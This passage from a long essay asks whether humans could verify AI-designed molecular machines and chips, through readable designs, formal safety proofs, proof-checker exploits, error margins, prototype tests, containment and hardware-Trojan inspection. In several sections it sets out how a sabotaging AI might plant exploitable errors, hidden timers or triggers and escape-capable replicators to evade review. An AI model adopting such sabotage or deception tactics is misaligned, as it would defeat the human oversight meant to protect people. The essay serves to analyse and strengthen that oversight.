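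At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi have gone further, with layouts of up to seven metal layers. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how their program starts with a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It simulates the circuit after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. A commercial foundry has made the chips. Chenna says the researchers can't explain why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly thirty years, can't say why the program's designs are better than his own.

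Their program contains no neural network and learns from no examples, so nobody could suspect deception. The simulator uses known physical laws to calculate how every layout behaves. Unlike the thirteenth-century readers, who didn't know the principles behind the air conditioner, Chenna and Hashemi know the principles behind their layouts, but they still have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Just by searching for whatever performs best, an honest superintelligent AI could easily produce designs that are equally hard to explain.

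A reviewer who followed the LessWrong rule strictly would reject these chips and lose a real improvement without protecting anyone, because a bad radio chip would only perform poorly. That would change if people's lives depended on the circuit. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which presents an AI method for designing radio circuit boards, warns against treating its simulations as sufficient validation for manufacture or safety-critical use. It calls for expert review and physical tests as well.

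Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tested how well an AI, Claude Opus 5.5, could understand such layouts without a calculator, simulator or any other tool. It received each layout as text and had to describe it as an ordinary circuit, then predict how it would respond to signals between 20 and 100 gigahertz. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but its predictions were less accurate. On the eight designs that an optimising program had produced, its average error was 0.30 on a standard scale, where guessing the same value every time gave 0.76. When estimating the frequency each of these eight was designed for, it came within 15 per cent for all three designs meant for 80 gigahertz, but for none of the five meant for 40.

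On five layouts that the researchers had filled in at random, the average error was only 0.15. The optimised layouts were harder to read, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to review an AI's work by reading it, though the samples are small. Claude's mistakes came mainly from misreading the circuit, and less from its arithmetic. Background knowledge helped a good deal. Without a table showing how simple shapes behave, the error on the optimised designs rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

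Claude did better at repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven designs that failed their specifications and let it change at most twelve tiles in each, with five simulations to test the changes. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. So a reader with a partial and somewhat wrong picture of a circuit can still fix it, given a clear target and a trustworthy simulator to test each attempt. People deciding whether to build a fabricator would have a harder task, because they would need to predict what it does before anyone switches it on, and their target would include all the things it must never do.

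### Whether clear designs are too weak

The radio chips suggest that insisting on clarity means giving up some capability. Critics of the LessWrong rule think it means giving up everything useful, and one wrote that a design people can easily understand isn't powerful enough to be valuable. Yudkowsky takes a similar view. He argues that if you can foresee all the effects of what an AI does, it must be much weaker than humans in that field, because you couldn't guarantee the same about a hostile human as clever as yourself. He sees little merit in safety that comes from weakness, since a sponge is also very safe.

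"Powerful enough" can mean different things, though. Yudkowsky means powerful enough for what he calls a pivotal use of AI, which would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of the scale is nanomachines that find and burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't recommend doing this. Such a design would have to work all over the world against people trying to stop it, and it's hard to believe anyone could foresee every effect. A hospital that wants better artificial blood, or a manufacturer that wants a stronger fibre, needs a much less powerful design. Yudkowsky would answer that such products don't protect anyone from a less careful laboratory. He may be right that people need more from AI than this, but a clear design for a useful product would still have value.

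"AGI Ruin" also gives a good example of a simple, powerful idea. For decades most neural networks used a curve called the sigmoid to turn each unit's input into its output, but the sigmoid transmitted the training signal poorly through many layers. Its replacement, which works much better, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Anyone can understand this rule in a few seconds, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and adopt it widely.

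Defenders of the rule in the LessWrong thread had cases like this in mind. One suggested that the formula for a strong alloy or a new drug might fit into a hundred characters, however hard it was to find. This is a fair reply to the claim that anything understandable must be weak, but it is less helpful about safety. The consequences of even a short formula can be very hard to work out, as they were for CCl₂F₂, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer.

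Engineers could measure how much performance they lose by choosing designs they can understand. Sengupta's group has begun to let designers choose how conventional a circuit's architecture is. *K-TRAIL* (2026), another paper on designing radio circuits with AI, cites the group's work on amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If the classical circuits perform almost as well, engineers would lose little by rejecting the non-intuitive ones. The result could be different for molecular machines, but researchers could test this in the same way, by asking for the best design of each kind and comparing their performance.

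### Drexler's argument from predictable engineering

Yudkowsky asks whether people could foresee all the effects of a design. Engineers almost never can, and Drexler argues in *Radical Abundance* (2013) that they seldom need to. Scientists have to study nature however complicated it is, but engineers can choose to build only machines whose behaviour they can predict well enough with existing knowledge. People built sound bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Nobody can predict the swirls in turbulent water flowing through a pipe, but the tap still works because the swirls have a limited size and the plumber has allowed for them.

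Drexler applies this to molecular machines, where the unpredictable part is the constant jostling caused by heat. Nobody can say where the tip of a tool arm will be at a given instant, but its typical displacement is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness and kT, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, is the energy scale of the jostling. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is about 0.02 nanometres. If an operation fails whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres to either side, about one in a million operations will fail. *Nanosystems* assumes a million operations a second, so the arm would fail roughly once every second.

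An arm four times as stiff moves half as far, and the same failure then happens about once in several hundred million years. The engineer still can't predict the motion in detail, but no longer needs to. Drexler applied the same reasoning when the director of a nanotechnology centre told him that his methods for simulating molecules were inaccurate. He agreed that they were too crude for some biological molecules, but thought them more than accurate enough for the stiff gears and bearings he was studying.

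He also argues that engineers enclose machines, putting a computer in a case or an engine under a hood, partly to keep out conditions they can't predict. Most of the remaining problems occur where the machine meets its surroundings, as when barnacles grow on a ship's hull or the body reacts to a pacemaker. By this standard, a desktop fabricator with a clean, sealed interior is a far better candidate for review than Freitas's artificial blood cells, which would operate inside the human body.

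This suggests a more practical rule for reviewers than "reject what you don't understand". They could require the AI to use only stiff parts, familiar chemistry, wide margins and a sealed enclosure, and reject any other design, however well it performed. They would then need to understand how large the disturbances can get, which is much easier than understanding everything the machine does. bhauth would doubt that anyone can build such stiff machinery, at least in water, but a reviewer could ask the designer about that directly.

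This would help most against unintentional errors. Engineers choose margins to withstand heat, wear and bad luck, but a sabotaging AI would look for the weakest point in the design, and might find an interaction between parts that no human calculation includes. The enclosure also has to open at some point to let the fabricator's products out, and people would have to judge each product in the environment where it will be used.

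### The question nobody asked

In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the user may understand the machine well, and the AI isn't hiding anything. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. It works, so he shares the plans online, and soon the world has clean, cheap power. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but it had no reason to bring this up. Other people eventually work it out, and by then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home and nobody can take the plans back.

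This generator would probably have passed the LessWrong rule, because it looks safe to a reviewer who is thinking about generators. Restricting access to the AI would not have helped either, since the person who asked for the plans meant well.

One commenter thought the lesson was too obvious to be worth stating. Nothing is guaranteed never to cause harm, the commenter argued, so a warning should show that the harm is likely or serious enough to act on. Wentworth replied with a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers. Mistakes were bound to continue as long as safety depended on every pilot being careful. He thinks the same applies to people who ask a powerful AI for designs, because users have to think of the right question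 every time, whereas the AI's makers have to build in the right safeguards only once.

The commenter found this more persuasive but still too strong, because accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and they might keep falling towards zero. Who is right depends on how quickly people learn. If the chance of overlooking a catastrophic use for a new design were 1 per cent every year, the chance of doing so at least once in 300 years would be about 95 per cent. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved each year, the chance of ever doing so would stay below 2 per cent. But people have learned about accidents mostly by having them, which works badly if the first accident involves a homemade thermonuclear bomb.

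One remedy is to ask the AI broader questions, such as whether sharing the plans is a good idea or what else people should ask. Reviewers could put a standard list of such questions to it for every design, which would take little effort and be valuable if the AI is honest. Training inventors to think about unintended consequences would also help. But if the AI answers that the design can't become a bomb and explains why, people can rely on that answer only as far as they can judge the explanation or have grounds for trusting the AI.

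Another commenter doubted that a model trained to imitate human writing would know to give the warning. If 99 of 100 people who invented such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, only the one who missed it would publish, and a model that learned from published work would miss it too. This problem matters less for an AI that works out the physics for itself, as a superintelligent designer presumably would.

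Other readers said that the story is really about misuse, and that the solution is to control who gets dangerous technology. That seems right about the generator, but somebody has to recognise a technology as dangerous before anyone thinks of controlling it. One reader also objected that a bomb-maker needs more than a design. The reader pointed out that a truck driver had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, yet such bombs aren't going off everywhere, because the materials are hard to obtain and the work is hard to conceal. A fabricator that could make enrichment centrifuges would weaken this protection, though it could not make uranium out of other elements.

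## Could the design come with a proof that it is safe?

The most technical proposal in the 2022 LessWrong thread was for the AI to deliver a formal proof of safety with every design. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so an ordinary computer program can check it without any knowledge of chemistry. In principle, people could then accept a design as hard to understand as Chenna and Hashemi's radio chips, but they would still need to understand exactly what the AI had proved.

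### The model, the specification, the proof and the checker

A safety proof starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of the device and its surroundings. A specification lists what the device must do and what it must never do. The proof shows that everything that can happen in the model meets the specification, and a program called the checker verifies the proof line by line.

Suppose a device contains a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 with every operation, and the device releases its contents if the counter ever reads 7. The model is the starting value and the rule for changing it. The specification is that the counter never reads 7. Running the device for a year can't establish this, because the release might come later, but a short proof can. The counter starts at an even number and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never reads 7, which is odd.

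A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, such as every possible pair of 64-bit numbers. In 2023, engineers reported proving that a circuit divides such numbers correctly, and the proof took seven and a half hours of computing.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how clever they were. A superintelligent AI could find proofs that no human would think of, but the checker compares each line with the same short list of rules, and "7 is even" doesn't follow from those rules however clever the AI is. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is only 300 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this approach, since the AI only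 needs a proof for its own design and people can refuse a design that comes without one.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, and is too long for anyone to read in full. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

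### Attacks on the checker

A sabotaging AI that can't prove a false statement might look for a bug in the checker instead. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within about an hour, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

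Lean's developers (2026) acknowledged that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. The usual defence is to run a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Lean has also fixed another bug that let through a bogus proof which nanoda accepted too. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, but a determined saboteur can get past them by finding one flaw in each.

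Even so, the checker is probably the easiest part of the scheme to make trustworthy. It is small, and people can write several versions in a much simpler logic than Lean's and prove properties of the checker itself. Tegmark and Omohundro would let the AI write the design and the proof, but never the checker.

### What AI can already prove about software

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour a proof required. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program. Few projects could put that much work into a proof.

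AI has very quickly reduced the cost of formal verification. Inc. Russia reports that Chuyue Sun and colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

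Programmers already had fuzz tests for these libraries, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned these tests into theorems stating that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof assistant called Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and apply to programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude also patched bugs it came across. The effort took a few weeks.

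These are impressive results about a narrow property. A library that never crashed but returned wrong answers would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a similar limit in lean-zip, a compression library with a proof of correctness. One of its main theorems is that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The author had an AI agent attack the library for a weekend, with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs, one in behaviour that nobody had written a specification for and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

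A fabricator's control software would be a good candidate for proofs like these. The LessWrong critic's question about who would write the controls was a very strong objection in 2022. It is weaker now, because an AI can plausibly prove that a controller never carries out an order without a valid authorisation. Such a proof would help against misuse by outsiders, though an authorised customer could still order something dangerous.

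### Extending proofs to physical machines

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs well beyond software. They propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks for a proof before it allows a physical action. DNA synthesis machines, drones and chips that run AI would not operate without a proof of safety. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and leave the rest to machines.

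They also argue that nothing else can guarantee safety. Kurt Gödel showed that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. So if no proof of safety exists, the axioms must allow some situation in which the machine does harm, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI might bring it about. This is correct about the axioms. But when the axioms describe chemistry, a proof may be missing only because people know too little to rule out a reaction that never happens. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

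*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and a large group including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalised the programme. Its approach requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the verified code and finding the proof. AI now does both, but the specification still depends heavily on people. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI can prove anything about it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that having AI write the specifications as well can give developers a false sense of security.

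That warning matters more when the AI may be hostile. Suppose the AI helps write the rule that an artificial blood cell never opens its shell while the patient's blood chemistry is normal. If it defines "normal" so narrowly that no patient ever qualifies, every possible design satisfies the rule, and the proof would be short and valid. People would have to notice the problem by reading the definitions, so safety would still depend on human review, though of a much shorter document than the design.

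### A fabricator that cannot copy itself

A natural thing to ask of a fabricator is that it cannot copy itself without a component that people supply. Engineers who study self-copying machines call such a component a vitamin. Say that every working fabricator contains one cartridge, which people make somewhere else. Let N be the number of working fabricators, U the number of unused cartridges they have, and V the number of cartridges people have delivered so far. At the start there is one fabricator and nothing else, so N = 1 and both U and V are zero. The claim to prove is that

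N + U ≤ 1 + V

at all times. A delivery adds one to U and one to V, which adds one to each side. Completing a new fabricator uses up a cartridge, so N rises by one, U falls by one and the total stays the same. Taking a cartridge out of an old fabricator does the reverse. Breakages only make the left side smaller. The inequality therefore survives every step, however many there are. Since U can't be negative, N is never more than 1 + V, and if people stop delivering cartridges the number of fabricators stops growing.

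A proof checker would accept this argument almost instantly. The hard part is showing that a fabricator can't make a cartridge and can't complete a copy without one, both of which the argument assumes.

People could secure the first assumption by choosing materials that lack an element the cartridge needs. Suppose the cartridge needs 100 atoms of germanium, and the feedstock contains only carbon and hydrogen. Chemical reactions never turn one element into another, so no sequence of operations can produce the germanium. This argument suits a safety proof because it doesn't depend on reaction rates. But real feedstock has impurities. If one atom in a billion is germanium, then 100 billion atoms of feedstock contain enough for a cartridge, and that much carbon weighs about two trillionths of a gram. The proof would need to include a limit on impurities or show that the fabricator can't collect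 them.

To support both assumptions, the model would have to contain at least:

- every part of the fabricator, and the ways in which each part can wear out, break or react with its neighbours;
- every reaction the tools can cause, including the unwanted ones, and how fast each goes;
- the feedstock and its impurities;
- the control software and every instruction it will accept;
- the world outside the enclosure, if products or loose parts can reach it and use materials they find there.

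People would also need evidence that the machine they built matches the model, which is a matter for physical tests.

The second assumption depends on the meaning of "copy". If a copy is a machine with the same atoms in the same places, the theorem is easy to prove and nearly worthless, because a slightly different machine without germanium would not count as a copy. Such substitutions are realistic, since CBN's chemists have already replaced the germanium atom in one of their tools with carbon. A fabricator might also make a set of harmless-looking parts that assemble themselves after they leave the enclosure.

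A broader definition would count any machine that can build more machines. This covers the variants, but now the proof has to show that nothing the fabricator can make from carbon and hydrogen could build another fabricator, and nobody has a theory of which arrangements of atoms can do that. A more practical specification would deliberately forbid more than necessary, for example by limiting the fabricator to solid objects with no moving parts. That would rule out many useful products, including most of those that make fabricators attractive.

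A proof that the fabricator cannot copy itself would not show that it is harmless, since a single machine could make poison. Harm is much harder to define than copying. A specification has to refer to quantities in the model, such as a substance's concentration in the blood or the temperature at which it burns. A proof that the refrigerant dichlorodifluoromethane was neither poisonous nor flammable could have been correct, and its chlorine would still have damaged the ozone layer.

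Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can't list everything a new molecule must not disrupt.

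### An error of a tenth of an electronvolt

Suppose people solved the problem of definitions. The model would still contain numbers that somebody had measured or calculated, and small errors in some of them have large effects. The most important for a molecular machine are reaction barriers. A barrier is the energy that a group of atoms needs before a reaction can happen, usually given in electronvolts (eV). The rate of the reaction is approximately

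rate = A × exp(−E / kT)

where E is the barrier, A is the number of attempts per second, typically around 10¹³, and kT is the same thermal energy as in the calculation for Drexler's tool arm. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 0.02585 eV. If the true barrier is 0.1 eV lower than the calculated one, the reaction goes exp(0.1/0.02585) times as fast as predicted, or about 48 times.

Chemists regard a calculation as very accurate if it is within about 0.04 eV, and everyday methods often get energy barriers wrong by 0.1 eV or more. Suppose there are a billion artificial blood cells, each of which bursts if one particular bond breaks. If the calculated barrier to breaking that bond is 1.7 eV, each bond should last more than 100 million years on average, so about nine cells would burst in a year. If the barrier is really 1.6 eV, more than 400 would burst. The AI could use the calculated barrier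 to prove, with every step valid, that fewer than twenty cells burst in a year, and the conclusion would still be false of the real cells.

Honest errors like this are roughly random with respect to safety. Some make the device safer than predicted, and most affect reactions that don't matter. A saboteur would look for the few errors that matter. If the calculated barrier of 1.7 eV were 0.4 eV too high, the bond would last about 22 years on average instead of 100 million. Most cells would then survive a clinical trial, and a checker would find nothing wrong with the proof.

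A rough calculation shows how much searching for errors would help a saboteur. If errors in calculated barriers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, about one calculated barrier in 30,000 is at least 0.4 eV too high. If an honest designer relies on 100 critical barriers, the chance of including such an error is about 0.3 per cent. A saboteur who could examine a million possible reactions, and knew their true barriers, would have about 30 such errors to choose from. Real errors don't follow a neat bell curve, and they tend to cluster in certain kinds of chemistry, so a saboteur who knew which kinds would find them more easily.

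### Safety margins

Engineers can respond by requiring the AI to prove that the cells are safe even if every barrier is 0.5 eV lower than calculated. A fairly small increase in the barriers provides this margin, because a bond's lifetime grows exponentially with its barrier. To keep the bond's lifetime above 100 million years, its calculated barrier has to rise from 1.7 to 2.2 eV. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, so the stiff, diamond-like parts that Drexler favours would easily meet the requirement, but soft biological materials often wouldn't.

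Under the bell curve above, with a margin of 0.5 eV, a saboteur who searched a million reactions would have about a one in four chance of finding a large enough error. That is a great improvement, but it isn't reassuring if a superintelligent AI could search a billion. People would do better to refuse any design that uses a reaction whose barrier they haven't measured themselves. The designer could then exploit only the errors in those measurements, which are probably much smaller.

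The list must also include unwanted reactions, because a margin on every barrier in the model gives no protection against a reaction the model leaves out. The cautious approach is to assume the worst about anything unknown, for example by treating any two surfaces that come within a certain distance as able to react in every possible way. A design that passes under this assumption is safe whatever the true chemistry between them. But mechanosynthesis works by bringing reactive molecules very close together, so too much caution would rule out the machine altogether. Tegmark and Omohundro list a related open challenge. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that researchers need to bound the errors in the approximation and turn them into bounds on behaviour.

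### Critics of the programme

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the errors may be too large and too varied to bound. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Engineers have known this for decades, so Dickson finds it puzzling that advocates of proofs for AI safety have mostly dismissed it.

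Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that within a decade, people are likely to face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, but this doesn't provide the missing measurements, and needing a guarantee doesn't make one possible. Dickson's objection is very strong for a device that works inside the human body. It is weaker for a sealed fabricator that contains only a few elements in a cold vacuum, because its designers can choose the starting conditions and leave out most of what they can't predict.

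*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This seems less serious for nanotechnology than Dickson's point, because physicists already have equations that describe ordinary chemistry extremely well. But nobody can solve those equations exactly for large groups of atoms, so a saboteur that could solve them better than its reviewers wouldn't need new physics.

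Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. One of his arguments is that AI models are far too large for the available tools, since even a small one has billions of parameters. This is a serious problem for proving that an AI is safe. It matters less here, because the proof would be about the fabricator and wouldn't require understanding the AI that designed it.

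His more relevant argument is that proofs only move the problem. He sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties people care about, to the specification, to what engineers build, to the real world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a proof that a system is safe according to a world model, so someone still has to convince him that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

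The gaps exist even where no chemistry is involved. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a mathematical proof that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone has to read the formal statements and compare them by hand.

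Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem to the assumptions, but those may be easier to check. A fabricator has millions of parts and more possible histories than anyone could examine. If the AI supplies a valid proof, people can concentrate on its assumptions instead of checking those histories one by one. They can also reuse the same table of measured barriers for later designs. A proof helps most when its assumptions are few and specific. If the safety of an artificial blood cell depends on a barrier of 1.7 eV, chemists can try to measure that barrier before anyone injects a cell.

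## What could tests on physical prototypes establish?

A prototype follows the laws of chemistry even if the designer's model gets them wrong. CBN's chemists couldn't tell from calculated bond strengths whether their carbon would stay on the silicon, so they settled the question by pressing the surfaces together.

Tests can also catch a false number that a safety proof relies on. Suppose a proof assumes that the barrier to breaking a critical bond in the artificial blood cells is 1.7 eV, when the true figure is 1.3 eV. Even the weaker bond would last for years at room temperature, but chemists could find the error in an afternoon by heating some empty shells to 400 K (127 °C). At that temperature, the usual formula for reaction rates gives the stronger bond an average life of about eight years and the weaker one about 40 minutes.

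Engineers call this accelerated ageing. It works as long as heat speeds up the same reaction that would cause the failure in use. Engineers could not heat the cells this way in blood, because blood cooks at a much lower temperature. The oven would therefore reveal a weak bond in the shell, but not slow damage to the shell from something in the plasma.

### What a clean record shows

By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If each device fails with probability p, the chance that n of them all work is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. Drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety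 signals*. A drug that 3,000 people took with no cases of liver failure might still cause it in one patient in a thousand.

A million trials without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million, which still allows about three million failures among a trillion devices. That many failures could easily occur in one patient, since a trillion of Freitas's artificial red blood cells would fit in a cubic centimetre and a human body contains about 30 trillion natural ones. Three million burst shells might do no harm, but even one failure could be too many if it meant that a device began copying itself.

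The cells' small size also helps with testing, because three trillion would fit in a teaspoon and a laboratory could in principle test enough to bring the limit down to one failure in a trillion. But a single faulty device among them would be hard to notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that there were none, and how many patients it followed and for how long. If the cells wear out with age, watching a trillion of them survive a week would reveal little about what happens to them in the tenth year.

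The trials also have to be independent. Devices in one flask share the same temperature, feedstock batch and design. If a fever would burst them all, testing a trillion of them at normal body temperature would not reveal the problem.

### Behaviour that waits for a date, a place or a signal

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler describes a bridge that needs five cables to stay up and has ten. Each cable breaks about once a year, at random, and takes a day to replace. The bridge falls only if six cables break on the same day, so it should last more than ten million years. This calculation assumes that the cables break independently, so it is worthless if someone has fitted all ten with cutters set to go off on the same day.

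The rule of three fails in the same way. It applies to future use only if the conditions are like those of the trials, and a saboteur can choose a condition that the trials leave out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe tiny replicators that spread through the air until nearly everyone has inhaled one, then release a toxin together, on a timer. Testers would see no harm before the release, however many tests they ran. The trigger could also be a substance found only in city air, or a pattern of sound or radio waves. Testers can't try every possible signal, and they are very unlikely to find the right one by chance.

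Triggers like this have deceived regulators. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. University researchers had come across the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring instruments on board.

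This is a reason to test devices where people will use them. To guard against timers, a small group of volunteers could also start using the devices years before everyone else. If each device counts from the day it was made, the volunteers' devices would go off first, which would warn everyone else. An AI that knew about this early start could choose a longer delay, or have the fabricator set each device's counter so that they all finished on the same date.

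Searching a prototype for a hidden trigger may be more promising than waiting for the trigger to act. A timer needs something that counts or decays, and a radio trigger needs a receiver. Either would be much harder to hide in a solid block of fibre than in an artificial blood cell with sensors and a computer. But the search requires a way to determine what is inside the device.

### Testing in containment

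Drexler expected people to need a safe place to test even voracious replicators, so he proposed a sealed assembler laboratory about the size of a thumb. Its working space is a sphere no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers. Sensors, a demolition charge and a thick shell of diamond composite surround this space, with more sensors on the outside. If anything breaks through a sensor layer from either direction, the charge burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun and destroys the contents, while the diamond contains the pressure. Wires carry information out, but no object can leave. If engineers developed something useful inside, it would have to go through a public safety review before restricted machines built it outside the lab.

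The demolition charge is clever because it would destroy a device whatever the device was made of. Biologists depend much more on knowing what they are containing. In their most secure laboratories, staff wear suits with their own air supply, air leaves through fine filters, and heat or chemicals sterilise the waste. These precautions work against viruses because biologists know roughly how big viruses are, how they spread and what kills them.

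Ordinary precautions can fail against something unfamiliar. In the 1970s two epilepsy patients in Zurich caught Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, from electrodes that surgeons had used on a patient who had it. The hospital had treated the electrodes with alcohol and formaldehyde vapour, which kill most germs but don't reliably destroy the misfolded protein that causes the disease. These treatments might also fail to disable a machine made of diamond. Even familiar agents can escape when people neglect maintenance. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected farms near Pirbright, an English site with high-containment animal laboratories, and investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from the site's old drains.

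To contain an unfamiliar device, people would have to assume that it can't break down the wall chemically, slip through the filters or survive the sterilisation. Drexler thought containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge", because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. That is a fair assumption if the danger is an honest error, but not if it is sabotage by a superintelligent AI, which might design them to escape.

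Assemblers would have to build the sealed laboratory, so people couldn't use it to test the first ones. They would have to run those tests behind ordinary walls or in space, another option Drexler suggests. If the AI also designed the sealed laboratory, people would need a way to verify that design too.

A hair's-width chamber could hold a few hundred thousand of Freitas's blood cells but not a patient. Outside such a chamber, testers could proceed in stages, starting with separate parts in a vacuum and moving to complete devices among living cells, then in animals, and finally in a few volunteers. Each stage would give better evidence about real use but make mistakes harder to undo. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, cites a writer named Forrest, who suggested that interested parties agree on standard tests for hazardous assemblers. Such standards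 could specify the stages in advance, though it's hard to write a good test for a machine that nobody has seen.

### Is the object built the one people approved?

A perfect review of the plans offers little protection if the factory builds something else. Chip companies already worry about this because many send their designs to factories that other firms own. Someone there could add a hardware Trojan, a small hidden change that disables the chip or leaks secret data.

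In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well a microscope can find such changes in chips of four generations. They couldn't alter a finished chip, so one team altered the original design files at ten random places per chip. Compared with the altered files, each chip seemed to have four extra logic cells (small standard circuits) and six that differed from the plan. The other team didn't know where the changes were. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the files.

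| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of 40 changes to microchips, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. All three misses were on the newest chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team expects better microscopes and a clean room to help.

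These are good results, but the changes were in random places, and a real saboteur would choose replacements that resemble the originals as closely as possible. The method also assumes the design file is trustworthy. It can detect tampering by the factory, but if the AI put a harmful function in the design, a perfect match would only show that the factory had followed the design.

The inspection also destroys the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that people can examine only a few chips this way. By the rule of three, if 300 chips picked at random from a large batch all match the plans, and the inspection misses nothing, then probably fewer than about one per cent of the chips in the batch are altered.

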